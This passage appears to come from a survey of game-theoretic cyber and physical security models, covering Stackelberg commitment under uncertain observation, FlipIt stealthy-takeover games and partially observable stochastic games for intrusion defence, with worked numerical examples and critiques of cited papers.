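Korzhyk and colleagues also proposed a model in which the defender does not know whether the attacker sees its strategy. The defender commits to a distribution over its actions, and the attacker sees that distribution with probability p_obs and otherwise sees nothing. The game is a Stackelberg game when p_obs = 1 and a simultaneous-move game when p_obs = 0. If a Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, it is an equilibrium strategy for every value of p_obs.

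In other games even a small doubt can change the solution. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gives the following example, which is not a security game, with p_obs = 0.99. The leader chooses the column, the follower chooses the row, and the leader's utility comes first.

| Follower's action | Leader plays U | Leader plays D |
| --- | --- | --- |
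| EL | 9, 10 | 10, 0 |
| L | 0, 9 | 1, 8 |
| R | 1, 8 | 0, 9 |
| ER | 10, 0 | 9, 10 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the leader plays U and D equally often, the follower plays L and R equally often, and the leader gets 0.5. If the follower can see the leader's probabilities, the leader can get about 9.11 by playing U with probability 8/9, which makes the follower just willing to answer with EL. Playing D with probability 8/9 works equally well, with ER as the answer. If the probability of U is between 1/9 and 8/9, the follower chooses L or R, which is bad for the leader.

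Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the follower sees nothing. If the leader always chose the distribution that favours U, a follower who saw nothing would expect it and play EL. The leader could then gain by switching to the distribution that favours D. A follower who saw the switch would play ER, which is just as good for the leader as before. A follower who saw nothing would still play EL, and the leader would get about 9.89 instead of 9.11. So always favouring U is not an equilibrium, and neither is always favouring D.

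In the only equilibrium, the leader tosses a fair coin to choose between the two distributions and then draws its action from the chosen one. A follower who sees nothing mixes L and R equally. The leader gets about 9.03. It cannot merge the two stages by playing the average of the two distributions, because that average is an even split between U and D, and a follower who sees an even split plays L or R. In a security setting, the defender would secretly choose one of two inspection policies and then follow it consistently enough for a watcher to learn it. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr also give an algorithm for such games, which alternates between a Nash solver and a Stackelberg solver and always finishes in a finite number of steps.

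### Noisy, brief and partial views

Korzhyk and colleagues recount that in 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell questioned the value of commitment for leaders who commit to a single action that followers observe with some error. The small game with rows a and b illustrates the problem. If the column player sees the row perfectly, the row player can commit to b, get d in reply, and earn 2. Now suppose the column player misreads the row 1 percent of the time. If it is certain that the row player has chosen b, it will treat any sighting of a as an error and play d regardless. The row player can then earn 3 by switching to a, so it has no reason to keep its commitment to b.

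Later economists replied that mixed strategies can preserve the leader's advantage. In this game, the row player can play b 99 percent of the time and a 1 percent of the time. When the column player sees a, it is then equally likely to be a real a or a misread b, so the column player can punish it by playing c about half the time. This keeps the row player willing to mix, and the row player earns about 1.99, almost as much as with perfect observation.

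Real attackers also have limited time to watch. In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues model an attacker who starts with a prior belief about the defender's mixed strategy, sees a fixed number of draws from it, updates by Bayes' rule, and then attacks. With two possible defences and a uniform prior, an attacker who has seen one of them k times in n observations estimates its probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2).

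An and colleagues found a case in which, contrary to what one would expect, the defender does better as the attacker sees more. Two targets are worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker, and the defender can protect one. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

- With one observation, the attacker always hits the target it did not see the defender protect. The defender has to protect the two about equally and gets −0.497.
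- With two observations, the attacker may see each target protected once. It then hits the more valuable one. The defender can exploit this by protecting that target about 61 percent of the time, and it gets −0.469.

The defender would also get about −0.497 against an attacker who saw the probabilities exactly, so the second observation helps the defender only because two observations are so few. An and colleagues warn that exploiting details like this could hurt the defender badly if the defender's estimate of the number of observations is slightly wrong.

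They also tested how much a defender loses by misjudging the number of observations, using random games with five targets and payoffs between −100 and 100. A defender who planned for ten observations against an attacker who made only one lost 21.3 compared with planning for the correct number. A defender who planned for one against an attacker who made ten lost 41.0. Overestimating the number generally led to smaller losses than underestimating it. A defender who used the ordinary Stackelberg strategy, which assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities exactly, lost between 26.2 and 49.3.

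The size of these losses depends heavily on the attacker's prior. In the standard setting of the experiments, the attacker starts out believing that the defender protects all five targets equally, and holds this belief as firmly as if it had seen 55 draws, so ten real observations hardly change it. Much of the defender's gain therefore comes from knowing the attacker's prior, which An and colleagues assume is common knowledge. The gain was smaller when the prior came from solving a zero-sum version of the game.

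Some defences are visible and others are not, however long the attacker watches. Conitzer groups the defender's actions into sets that look identical from outside. The defender can build a reputation for how often it acts from each set, but not for what it does within a set, where it will always choose whatever suits it best. His example has four actions for the defender, whose utility comes first:

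| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the attacker sees nothing, the defender plays a, the attacker plays B, and the defender gets 2. If the attacker sees all the defender's probabilities, the defender can mix a and b equally, the attacker is willing to play A, and the defender gets 6.5. If a looks just like b to the attacker, and c just like d, the attacker would not believe that the defender plays b, because the defender could switch to a unnoticed and do better. The defender's best option is then to play a and d half the time each, while the attacker mixes A and B equally, which gives the defender 3.5. Finding such solutions is computationally hard in general, even if each action looks like at most one other.

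### Showing strength or hiding it

A defender may also be able to choose what the attacker sees. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues consider a police station that has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the other half. Three districts, A, B and C, need protection. The police lose 12 if an attack on A or B succeeds and 2 if an attack on C succeeds, and the attacker gains what the police lose.

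If the police reveal how many units they have and commit to their probabilities, they get −6 with one unit, which they split between A and B. With two units, they cover A and B seven eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time, and get −1.5.

Now suppose that the police always put one unit in plain clothes on two-unit days. The attacker sees one unit every day and cannot tell which kind of day it is. The police still cover A and B half the time each on one-unit days, and they cover both completely on two-unit days. Attacking A or B is worth 3 to the attacker on average and attacking C is worth only 2, so the attacker chooses A or B. The police still get −6 on one-unit days, but they get 0 on two-unit days.

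The result changes if the police gain 8 from catching an attacker in district C, so that the game is no longer zero-sum. With two units and a visible commitment, all three districts are equally attractive to the attacker. The attacker breaks the tie in favour of the police by attacking C, which gives the police 0.5. Hiding the second unit still gives them 0.

Guo and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games hiding resources is never worse for the defender than committing openly. The Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide in these games, so commitment gives the defender no extra benefit to lose through secrecy. In random games with 20 targets, they varied how nearly opposite the two players' payoffs were, with 1 meaning exactly opposite, and secrecy overtook commitment at about 0.93. They argue that this explains why real security forces use both, since most security problems are nearly zero-sum.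 The alarm game is far from zero-sum, because a false alarm lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and gives the attacker nothing.

The police example assumes that the attacker knows a lot. The attacker must know that two-unit days are as common as one-unit days, and must work out that the police always hide the second unit. An attacker who assumed that the visible unit was the only one would expect 6 from attacking A or B, and would still attack.

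### Three kinds of attacker on an attack graph

Willie Kouam and Stefan Rass apply these assumptions to computer networks in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*. They use an attack graph, whose nodes are vulnerabilities or compromised machines and whose links are exploits that lead from one to the next. The defender protects a few nodes and returns at random times, and the attacker advances a random number of steps between visits. If the attacker moves twice as often as the defender returns, it completes at least n steps with probability (2/3)^n. The attacker tries to maximise its chance of reaching a critical asset between two visits, and the defender tries to minimise it.

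Kouam and Rass compare a fully informed attacker, a blind one who thinks every deployment equally likely, and one with a probabilistic belief about the deployment. They allow the defender only fixed deployments because they consider randomised ones hard to carry out. Their fully informed attacker therefore sees the actual deployment, even though they call the game a Stackelberg game.

Their six-node example shows how much the attacker's information matters. The attacker starts at A and can reach the target through B or C, succeeding with probability 0.80 if it meets no protection. A longer route through D and E succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender can protect one node. If the attacker sees which node is protected, it avoids that node and succeeds with probability 0.80, whichever one the defender chooses.

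A defender who tosses a coin between B and C does much better if the attacker sees only the probabilities and not the result of the toss. Either short route then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40, and the long route is still worse for the attacker at 0.35. No other mixture does better for the defender. Since the game is zero-sum, 0.40 is also the Nash value, so the defender loses nothing if the attacker learns the probabilities. Seeing the result of the toss would raise the attacker's chance of success by 0.40, to 0.80.

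Kouam and Rass put the attacker's success against a belief-based defence at 0.60. This is what an attacker expects if it thinks each of the four nodes has a 1/4 chance of being the protected one, since (1 − 1/4) × 0.80 = 0.60. Its actual chance of success depends on its route. If the defender protects B, the chance is 0 through B and 0.80 through C. The paper's example also has an attacker go through B when it thinks B is slightly more likely to be protected than C. It should go through C, and swapping the two nodes repairs the argument.

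On average, a deployment optimised for the attacker's beliefs provably does at least as well as one optimised for an attacker who sees everything. It does strictly better if the attacker is close to switching between routes and a different deployment would exploit this. The average is over beliefs drawn from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities), and the defender is assumed to know its parameters because it has shaped the beliefs through deliberate leaks. If the attacker's beliefs come from somewhere else, the guarantee no longer applies. Against an attacker who sees the deployment, the belief-based defence can never do better than the one designed for that attacker, and it may do worse.

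The three regimes were the same in one of their case studies and different in the others:

- **MARA**, a modular robot arm, has a graph of 9 nodes. The optimised defences beat both simple rules that Kouam and Rass tried, which were guarding the shortest path and guarding nodes at random. The deployment designed for a fully informed attacker could do worse against one with uncertain beliefs.
- **MiR100**, a mobile warehouse robot, has 16 nodes. All three regimes gave the same deployment and the same results. With five protected nodes, the attacker succeeded with probability 0.025, against 0.167 if the defender guarded the shortest path.
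- **Unguard**, a deliberately vulnerable web application, has 33 nodes. The regimes gave different deployments. With five protected nodes, the optimised defences cut the attacker's success to 0.09, against 0.275 for guarding the shortest path.

The difference comes from the number of routes available to the attacker. On the MiR100 graph, every path from one of the entry points to three of the four targets passes through a single node, and many entry points have only one route to a given target. Knowing the deployment helps an attacker little when there is no other route. Unguard has four largely separate attack routes and no node that blocks them all, so an attacker who learns where the sensors are can choose a different route. All these figures assume that a sensor always detects an attacker who reaches a protected node.

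## Does either side see the other's moves? Games of stealthy takeover

Defenders often have to act without knowing whether an attack has already succeeded. A company that changes its passwords every three months usually can't tell whether a thief has the current ones, so its main decision is how often to change them. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) turns this decision into a game.

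### The rules of FlipIt

Two players compete for one resource, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a server. The defender controls it at the start. Either player can seize it at any moment, at a fixed cost, and whoever moved last controls it. An attacker's move might be a phishing campaign that yields a password, and a defender's might be a password reset or a clean reinstallation of a server. Neither player sees the other move, so players sometimes waste a move on a resource they already control.

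Van Dijk and colleagues first describe a version in which each player has a button and a light, and the light flashes if pushing the button changed who controls the resource. Their standard version has no light, so players learn nothing even from their own moves.

Each player's utility, which van Dijk and colleagues call its benefit, is

β_i = γ_i − k_i α_i

where i is 0 for the defender and 1 for the attacker, γ_i is the long-run share of time that the player controls the resource, α_i is its average number of moves per unit of time, and k_i is the cost of one move. The unit of cost is the value to that player of controlling the resource for one unit of time. If time runs in days, a defender with k_0 = 2 pays as much for a move as two days of control are worth to it.

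### Moving at regular intervals

Suppose each player i moves every 1/α_i days. Each picks the time of its first move at random, because an opponent who knew the exact times could move immediately after each one.

If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, consider the interval between two of the defender's moves. The attacker moves during it with probability α_1/α_0, and at most once. That move is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, so the attacker then holds the resource for half the interval on average. Its share of the time is α_1/(2α_0), and the defender's benefit is

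β_0 = 1 − α_1/(2α_0) − k_0 α_0.

If the defender moves less often than the attacker, the same argument about the attacker's intervals gives the defender α_0/(2α_1) of the time, and

β_0 = α_0 (1/(2α_1) − k_0).

The defender's best response depends on the attacker's rate:

- **Above 1/(2k_0):** every rate gives the defender a negative benefit, so it should stop moving altogether.
- **Below 1/(2k_0):** the defender gains by speeding up until it overtakes the attacker. Its benefit then peaks where the derivative of the first formula, α_1/(2α_0²) − k_0, is zero, which is at α_0 = √(α_1/(2k_0)).
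- **Exactly 1/(2k_0):** the defender gets 0 from any rate between 0 and 1/(2k_0).

The attacker's best response is the same with the subscripts swapped.

The square-root formula always gives a player a higher rate than its opponent's, so the two players cannot both follow it. If one player stopped moving, the other could slow down until the first would benefit from moving again. So in equilibrium at least one player must be indifferent. If it is the attacker, the defender's rate is 1/(2k_1). For this to be the defender's best response, the attacker's rate must be k_0/(2k_1²). This is an equilibrium if the defender's cost is lower, and the roles swap if the attacker's cost is lower. If the costs are equal, both players move at rate 1/(2k_0).

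| Defender's cost, attacker's cost | Defender moves every | Attacker moves every | Defender's share of time | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1.5 | 3 days | 4.5 days | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 8 days | 4 days | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The player with the higher cost always gets a benefit of 0, and the other gets 1 minus the ratio of the lower cost to the higher. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the cost of defensive moves, for example by running servers as virtual machines that the defender can rebuild from a clean copy.

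### What the players must know

Neither player in this game observes anything, but van Dijk and colleagues assume that both know the two costs used in the calculation. The attacker's cost, k_1, is relative to how much it values control, so it depends on both what the attacker can do and what it wants. An intruder with cheap tools and little interest in the server can have the same k_1 as one with expensive tools and a strong interest.

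An operator in the alarm game could manage without knowing the attacker's payoffs by recording past attacks and responding to the observed rate. A FlipIt defender that gets no feedback has no such record, so it has to calculate the attacker's rate from the costs or get it from another source.

The defender can lose a lot by getting k_1, the attacker's cost, wrong. In the first row of the table, a defender who believes the attacker's cost is 3 instead of 1.5 moves every six days. An attacker who learns this rate and responds optimally moves about every 4.2 days, and the defender's benefit falls from 0.33 to 0.19. If the defender believes the attacker's cost is only 1, it moves every two days. An attacker who learns this rate gives up, and the defender gets 0.5, which is more than its equilibrium benefit. Overestimating the threat helps here because the attacker knows the defender's rate.

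### What the attacker learns, and which schedule wins

Van Dijk and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback that a player might receive when it moves:

- **Non-adaptive:** it learns nothing.
- **Last move:** it learns exactly when the opponent last moved.
- **Full history:** it learns the time of every move so far.

A player might also learn something before the game starts, such as the opponent's average rate of play.

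Most of their results concern renewal strategies, in which a player draws each waiting time independently from a fixed distribution. If neither player gets feedback, a periodic schedule beats every other renewal strategy with the same average rate. A periodic schedule spaces its moves evenly, while an irregular one has some long gaps and some short ones. The opponent's moves are more likely to fall in the long gaps because they take up more of the time.

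Periodic play also works well against an attacker who knows the defender's rate but not the timing of its moves. If the defender moves slightly faster than 1/(2k_1), where k_1 is the attacker's cost per move, the attacker cannot recover its costs and drops out. When a move costs the defender 1 and the attacker 1.5, the defender's benefit approaches 2/3, twice what it gets in equilibrium, at almost the same rate of play. In the alarm game, too, the defender gains because an attacker who is watching stops attacking. If the attacker's cost is less than about 0.54 times the defender's, forcing it out is not worth the cost, and the defender does better to move slowly and accept control for only a small share of the time.

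An attacker who learns the time of the defender's last move can defeat a periodic schedule. After one or two moves, the attacker knows the whole schedule and can seize the resource immediately after each of the defender's moves. The defender then pays for its moves but controls the resource for almost none of the time. The defender can still drive the attacker out, but only by moving at a rate above 1/k_1, twice the rate it needs against an attacker who doesn't know the timing.

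The defender can avoid this by drawing its waiting times from an exponential distribution. The chance that it moves in the next hour is then the same however long ago it last moved, so the attacker learns nothing useful from the time of the last move. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that the attacker's best strategy is then to move periodically or not at all. Knowing the full history helps the attacker no more than knowing the time of the last move, because a defender with a renewal strategy draws each waiting time independently of the earlier ones.

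Under the exponential schedule, the defender sometimes moves twice in quick succession and wastes the second move. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore also simulated a delayed exponential schedule, in which the defender waits for a fixed time after each move before the random waiting time begins. The table gives the defender's benefit in each case. In the first row, both players play their equilibrium strategies. In the other rows, the defender chooses the best rate for its schedule and the attacker responds.

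| What the attacker learns | Defender's schedule | Costs 1 and 1.5 | Costs 2 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Periodic | 0.33 | 0 |
| The defender's average rate | Periodic | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Time of the last move | Periodic | 0.33 | 0 |
| Time of the last move | Exponential | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Time of the last move | Delayed exponential | 0.63 | 0.08 |

When the defender's cost is below about 0.85 times the attacker's, the best exponential schedule forces the attacker out, and a fast periodic schedule does equally well. Exponential play has an advantage only above that ratio. The delayed schedule did better in every case that van Dijk and colleagues simulated, by 15 to 140 percent, but they could not show that it is the best possible.

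Two of their remarks don't fit their own results. They write that exponential play beats periodic play against an attacker who knows the defender's distribution and rate, if the attacker's cost is less than twice the defender's. But at equal costs, their formulas give the defender 0.50 for periodic play and 0.13 for exponential play. They also conclude that any feedback about the opponent benefits a player, although their theorem about exponential schedules shows that feedback can be worthless to an attacker.

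Games in which both players adapt to feedback remained an open problem. In *QFlip* (2019), a player uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to decide when to move against opponents with fixed schedules.

### Variants that change what the players know

Later researchers have mostly given the attacker more information. In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015), the attacker sees the defender's moves, the defender doesn't see the attacker's, and both have limited budgets.

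Farhang and Grossklags (2016) make the same assumption about who sees what in *FlipLeakage*, partly because software companies announce their patches. They also make attacks gradual. The attacker starts immediately after each defensive move, takes a random amount of time to gain full control, and steals information along the way. The defender's move removes only part of the attacker's foothold and cannot recover leaked information. The defender moves periodically, as Microsoft does with its monthly security updates. Moving periodically is less dangerous than in FlipIt because the attacker still needs time to take over after each defensive move.

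The defender in this model doesn't know how long a particular attack will take or how much of a foothold will survive, but it knows the distributions of both. The remaining parameters are common knowledge. The defender's best interval between moves depends only on its own move cost and the attacker's average speed, so here it needs to know the attacker's capability more than the attacker's goals. For example, when an attack takes 3.3 time units on average, the defender should move every 0.87 units if a move costs 0.2 and every 1.47 units if it costs 0.4. At a cost of 0.7 or more, it should give up.

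The attacker's cost and rewards still determine whether this is an equilibrium. If attacking costs too much, the attacker gives up, so the defender stops moving. The attacker can then attack once and keep the resource, which forces the defender to start moving again. In this case there is no equilibrium in pure strategies.

*FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends the game to several resources. In one version the attacker must control all of them to control the system, and in the other it needs only one. Suppose there are two servers and the players use the periodic schedules for costs of 1 and 1.5 on each server independently. The defender holds each server two thirds of the time. The attacker controls the system 1/9 of the time if it needs both servers and 5/9 of the time if it needs only one. A defender who doesn't know which version describes its network therefore can't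 tell whether this effort protects it well or poorly.

When they analyse the defender's schedules, Laszka and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the defender's strategy except the random draws. This follows the cryptographic principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

An insider adds a third player whose motives may be unknown. In some earlier models, the insider sold information to the attacker. In *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025), the insider may be malicious (stealing for its own gain), corrupt (paid by the attacker) or inadvertent (leaking by mistake), and the players know the probability of each type. The insider chooses what fraction of the defender's resource to steal or leak, while the defender and attacker choose how often to move. In some cases the insider leaks nothing, and the defender and attacker move at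 the same rates as in the FlipIt equilibrium.

This equilibrium is hard to accept as a Bayesian one. Jiao and colleagues say that each player knows its own type, but they have the insider choose a single fraction that maximises its average payoff over all three types, as if it did not know its own motives. They assume that the attacker's payment exceeds the cost of leaking, so an insider who knew it was corrupt would never choose to leak nothing.

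### Is it realistic that nobody sees anything?

In their survey, Collins and colleagues object to both halves of FlipIt's main assumption. Attackers usually know which machines they have compromised, and defenders usually have some evidence from logs and intrusion detection systems, even if it is unreliable.

How well the objection applies depends on the resource. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that a thief can check whether a stolen password still works by trying to log in, while a company that resets a password doesn't learn whether anyone had stolen it. A thief with a stolen decryption key can read messages without leaving a trace. The theft of a signing key is easier to notice, because a forged message may look wrong or its supposed sender may disown it. Laszka and colleagues mention a variant by Pham and Cid in which players can test who controls the resource before they move.

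Laszka and colleagues give three reasons for studying strategies that use no feedback. Defenders rarely know the attackers' strategies or even who the attackers are. A defender who randomises properly can make the attacker's feedback useless. Attackers who want to stay hidden in important systems may have few chances to explore them.

Treating a blind defender as a worst case is reasonable because a defender who commits to a schedule that ignores alerts gets the same benefit whether or not there are any. The argument doesn't extend to the attacker, and assuming a blind attacker is optimistic for the defender. If a move costs the defender 1 and the attacker 1.5, a defender who moves every three days expects a benefit of 1/3 in equilibrium. If the attacker turns out to know when the defender last moved, the attacker controls the resource almost all the time and the defender gets −1/3. The worst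 case is therefore a blind defender against an informed attacker, which FlipIt can represent by giving last-move feedback only to the attacker.

A blind defender who prepares for the worst case ignores useful evidence and keeps cleaning machines that show no sign of trouble. *Efficient State Estimation of a Networked FlipIt Model* (Collins, Gherna and colleagues, 2025) gives the defender a detector that sometimes mistakes clean computers for compromised ones and vice versa. The defender estimates which computers in a network are compromised. The attacker makes no choices, and attacks spread between connected computers with fixed probabilities, so there is no equilibrium to compute. The defender no longer needs to know the attacker's costs, but it does need to know those probabilities and the detector's error rates. Outside the FlipIt family, the defender in *ADAPTD* (2026) also sees alerts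 but not the attacker's progress.

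## Does the defender know the state of its own network?

Most defenders can see more of their system's state than a FlipIt player can, but not as much as they need. Horák points out in *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability* that victims of some advanced persistent threats did not notice the infection for several years. Chatterjee, Halappanavar and colleagues (2016) write in *Game Theory and Uncertainty Quantification for Cyber Defense Applications* that a realistic defender lacks information about its own system as well as about its attackers.

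### If the defender sees everything

The standard model of a system that changes during play is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of:

- a set of states, such as every combination of clean and compromised machines;
- an action set for each player;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, d, a), the chance that the system moves from state s to state s′ when the defender does d and the attacker does a;
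- payoffs R(s, d, a), which depend on the state as well as the actions;
- a discount factor γ below 1, which makes a loss tomorrow count for slightly less than a loss today.

If both players see the state, a strategy can be a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. The players can ignore the history, because the state contains everything that affects what happens next. For zero-sum games, Shapley showed that each state s has a value V(s), which is the value of a one-shot game with payoffs

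R(s, d, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, d, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The players therefore face one table per state, much like the table of the alarm game, except that the entries include the values of the states that may come next.

An example with one server shows how much it helps the defender to see the state. If the server is clean, an intruder gets in overnight with probability 1 percent and stays until the defender reinstalls the server. Each morning the defender can reinstall it and lose 2, or leave it alone and lose 11 that day if an intruder is inside. For now, the attacker makes no choices.

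| What the defender sees each morning | Best rule | Average loss per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the server is compromised | Reinstall if it is | 0.02 |
| An alert, with 90% detection and 5% false alarms | Reinstall after every alert | 0.13 |
| Nothing | Reinstall every six days | 0.60 |

A defender who sees the state of its network loses 2 on one morning in a hundred. A defender who sees nothing has to reinstall on a schedule, as in FlipIt. The alerts remove most of the extra loss from not seeing the state, but a defender who relies on them still loses more than six times as much as one who sees it.

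### From an alert to a belief

A partially observable stochastic game adds a set of possible observations for each player and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation based on the players' actions and the resulting state. In the server example, the defender observes either an alert or no alert. The probability of an alert is 0.9 if the server is compromised and 0.05 if it is clean.

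Suppose the defender reinstalled the server yesterday and an alert arrives this morning. Before the alert, the probability of compromise was 1 percent. Out of 10,000 servers in this position, 100 are compromised and 90 of those raise an alert. The other 9,900 are clean, and 495 of them raise an alert too. So the probability that this server is compromised is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154,

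or about 15 percent. The detector is right 90 percent of the time about compromised servers, but clean servers are so much more common that most alerts are false.

If the defender does nothing, the probability rises to 16.2 percent overnight because a new intruder may get in. Another alert the next morning raises it to about 78 percent, and a morning without an alert lowers it to 2 percent. This assumes that the detector's errors on different days are independent. An intruder who has found a way around the detector will probably evade it again the next day, so a morning without an alert should then lower the probability much less.

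The defender's rule now depends on its belief that an intruder is present, instead of on the actual state. If only today mattered, reinstalling would be worthwhile when 11 times this belief exceeds 2, that is, when the belief is above about 18 percent, and one alert would not be enough. But an intruder who stays today will still be there tomorrow, which adds about 3.1 to the expected later loss. This lowers the cut-off to 2/(11 + 3.1), or about 14 percent, so the defender should reinstall after a single alert. About five in six of these reinstallations are unnecessary.

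A one-player problem of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process. The defender needs to keep only its belief, which summarises the whole record of alerts and reinstallations. The problem is still difficult because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even for one server with two states.

### The attacker's strategy affects what an alert means

The 1 percent in this calculation comes from the attacker's behaviour. If the attacker got in on 10 percent of nights instead, the same alert would mean a 67 percent chance of compromise. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, write the general update as

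b′(s′) = (1/N) Σ b(s) π(a | s) T(o, s′ | s, d, a).

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new one, and π(a | s) is the probability that the attacker takes action a in state s. T is the probability that the defender observes o and the system moves to s′. The sum runs over old states and attacker actions, and N is the total probability of observing o after the defender takes action d.

A defender needs only b and T if its machine fails at random, but against an attacker it also needs π, the attacker's strategy. Because π depends on how the defender responds to alerts, an equilibrium determines both strategies together. In Alpcan and Başar's sensor game, for instance, the defender uses the attacker's equilibrium attack rate to calculate its belief after an alert.

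### An attacker who sees everything

In a general partially observable game the attacker is uncertain too, and the defender has to consider what the attacker believes. Horák and colleagues avoid this by studying one-sided games, in which only the defender lacks information. Each stage has four steps:

1. The attacker sees the current state. The defender does not.
2. Both choose an action at the same time.
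3. The system moves to a new state and produces an observation, such as an alert.
4. The defender sees the observation. The attacker sees the observation, the defender's action and the new state.

The attacker knows everything except what the defender is about to do. This is a strong assumption, because an intruder would need to read the defender's alert log to know this much. Horák and colleagues justify it as a worst case, because the defender can't tell what an intruder has learned from inside the network or from an insider.

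In a zero-sum game, a defender who plans for a fully informed attacker gets at least the computed value against a less informed one, because the less informed attacker can do nothing that the fully informed one could not. This guarantee depends on the payoffs being exactly opposite. In Korzhyk and colleagues' honeypot game, which is not zero-sum, the defender does far worse against the attacker who knows less.

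Giving the attacker this much information makes the game easier to solve. The attacker knows the state of the network, so the defender doesn't need to form beliefs about the attacker's beliefs. The attacker also knows its own strategy and every action and alert the defender has seen, so it can calculate the defender's belief exactly. Both players can then treat that belief as the state of the game.

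Khakpour and Parker's *Partially-Observable Security Games for Attack-Defence Analysis in Software Systems* uses the one-sided form for software with known but unrepaired vulnerabilities, where the defender can't detect some of the attacker's actions.

### Closing in on the value

Horák and colleagues solve one-sided games by adapting heuristic search value iteration, an algorithm for one-player problems. They use the adapted algorithm to find V*(b), the highest expected payoff the defender can guarantee when its belief is b.

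Suppose the defender fixes a strategy. The attacker sees the true state and gives its best response, so the strategy has a guaranteed payoff in each state. The strategy's payoff at belief b is the average of these payoffs weighted by b, which is a straight line in b when there are two states. V* is the upper edge of all such lines, so it is convex. Convexity lets the algorithm approximate V* at every belief after examining a limited number of them.

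The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on V*. The first lower bound is the payoff from choosing actions uniformly at random, since the defender can always do at least that well. The first upper bound comes from a version of the game in which the defender sees everything, since extra information can't hurt it in a zero-sum game. In the server example, the true loss of 0.13 similarly lies between the 0.02 of a fully informed defender and the 0.60 of a blind one.

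The algorithm then simulates play from the initial belief. At each belief it solves a one-stage game twice by linear programming, once with each bound as the value of later play. The solutions add a new line to the lower bound and a new point to the upper bound. The algorithm then moves to the next belief with the largest remaining gap, weighted by the probability of reaching it, and repeats. Discounting reduces the effect of errors far in the future, so each simulation can stop after finitely many stages. Horák and colleagues proved that the gap at the initial belief falls below any chosen tolerance in finite time.

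The defender's belief will be wrong if the real attacker doesn't play the equilibrium strategy. Horák and colleagues therefore have the defender also keep a list of the payoffs its strategy must still guarantee, one for each possible state. At each stage the defender considers only strategies that guarantee all of these payoffs, so it gets at least the computed value whatever the attacker does. It needs to know the attacker's strategy to hold accurate beliefs, but not to guarantee that value. It still needs to know the attacker's action set and all the probabilities in T.

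The tests used physical security problems, with payoffs scaled to a range of 100 and a tolerance of 1. In the largest game, an attacker tries to cross a graph past patrolled checkpoints. This game has 4,656 states and 121,239 possible transitions, and the algorithm solved it in 560 seconds. A version with one fewer patrol has only 964 states but took 640 seconds, because the remaining patrols are harder to coordinate. In a pursuit game on a grid with three rows, the time rose from 4.5 seconds with three columns to almost three hours with seven. With eight columns, the gap was still 1.245 after ten hours, above the tolerance.

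These sizes are small for computer networks. Twelve machines that can each be clean or compromised have 4,096 possible states, and each additional machine doubles that number.

### Honeypots against an intruder who spreads

*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) deals with this growth in a game about lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from machine to machine. The attacker may control any subset of the network. The defender has only imperfect evidence of which subset it is, and tries to stop the attacker by rearranging honeypots. Because the game is one-sided, the attacker learns after each move where the honeypots were, so a honeypot can surprise it only if the defender keeps the next arrangement unpredictable.

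A full belief about a network of 20 machines contains more than a million probabilities, one for each set of machines the intruder might control. Horák and colleagues replace it with 20 numbers, the probability that each machine is compromised. This discards information about which machines are likely to be compromised together. For example, two machines each have a 50 percent chance of compromise if the intruder always controls exactly one of them, but also if it is equally likely to control both or neither. The algorithm lets the attacker pick the full belief that is worst for the defender among those that fit the 20 numbers. The result can therefore understate what the defender can achieve but never overstate it.

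In their experiments, the compact method scaled better than the earlier algorithm by orders of magnitude and lost less than 1 percent in quality. Their quality can be compared only on networks small enough for the earlier algorithm to handle. Horák acknowledges in the thesis that the compact solution is not guaranteed to be close to optimal on larger networks.

### When neither side sees everything

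Suppose the intruder on the server can't see the alert log. Whether it should steal data now or lie low depends on how likely the defender thinks an intrusion is. That probability is 15 percent after an alert and about 0.1 percent without one, so the intruder needs a belief about the defender's belief. To predict the intruder's choice, the defender needs a belief about that belief, and so on. This resembles the regress that Harsanyi handled by giving players types, but here every new private observation adds to it.

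In a one-sided game the players can replace the defender's history with its belief, because both players know that belief. With private information on both sides, the known general methods have to keep track of possible histories. Over four mornings, with an alert or no alert each time, a defender can face 30 situations (2 + 4 + 8 + 16). With two actions available in each, it has 2³⁰ deterministic plans, or about a billion. A fifth morning raises the number to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Horák reports that an exact method that builds such plans step by step could handle only about four moves, even in a trivial game.

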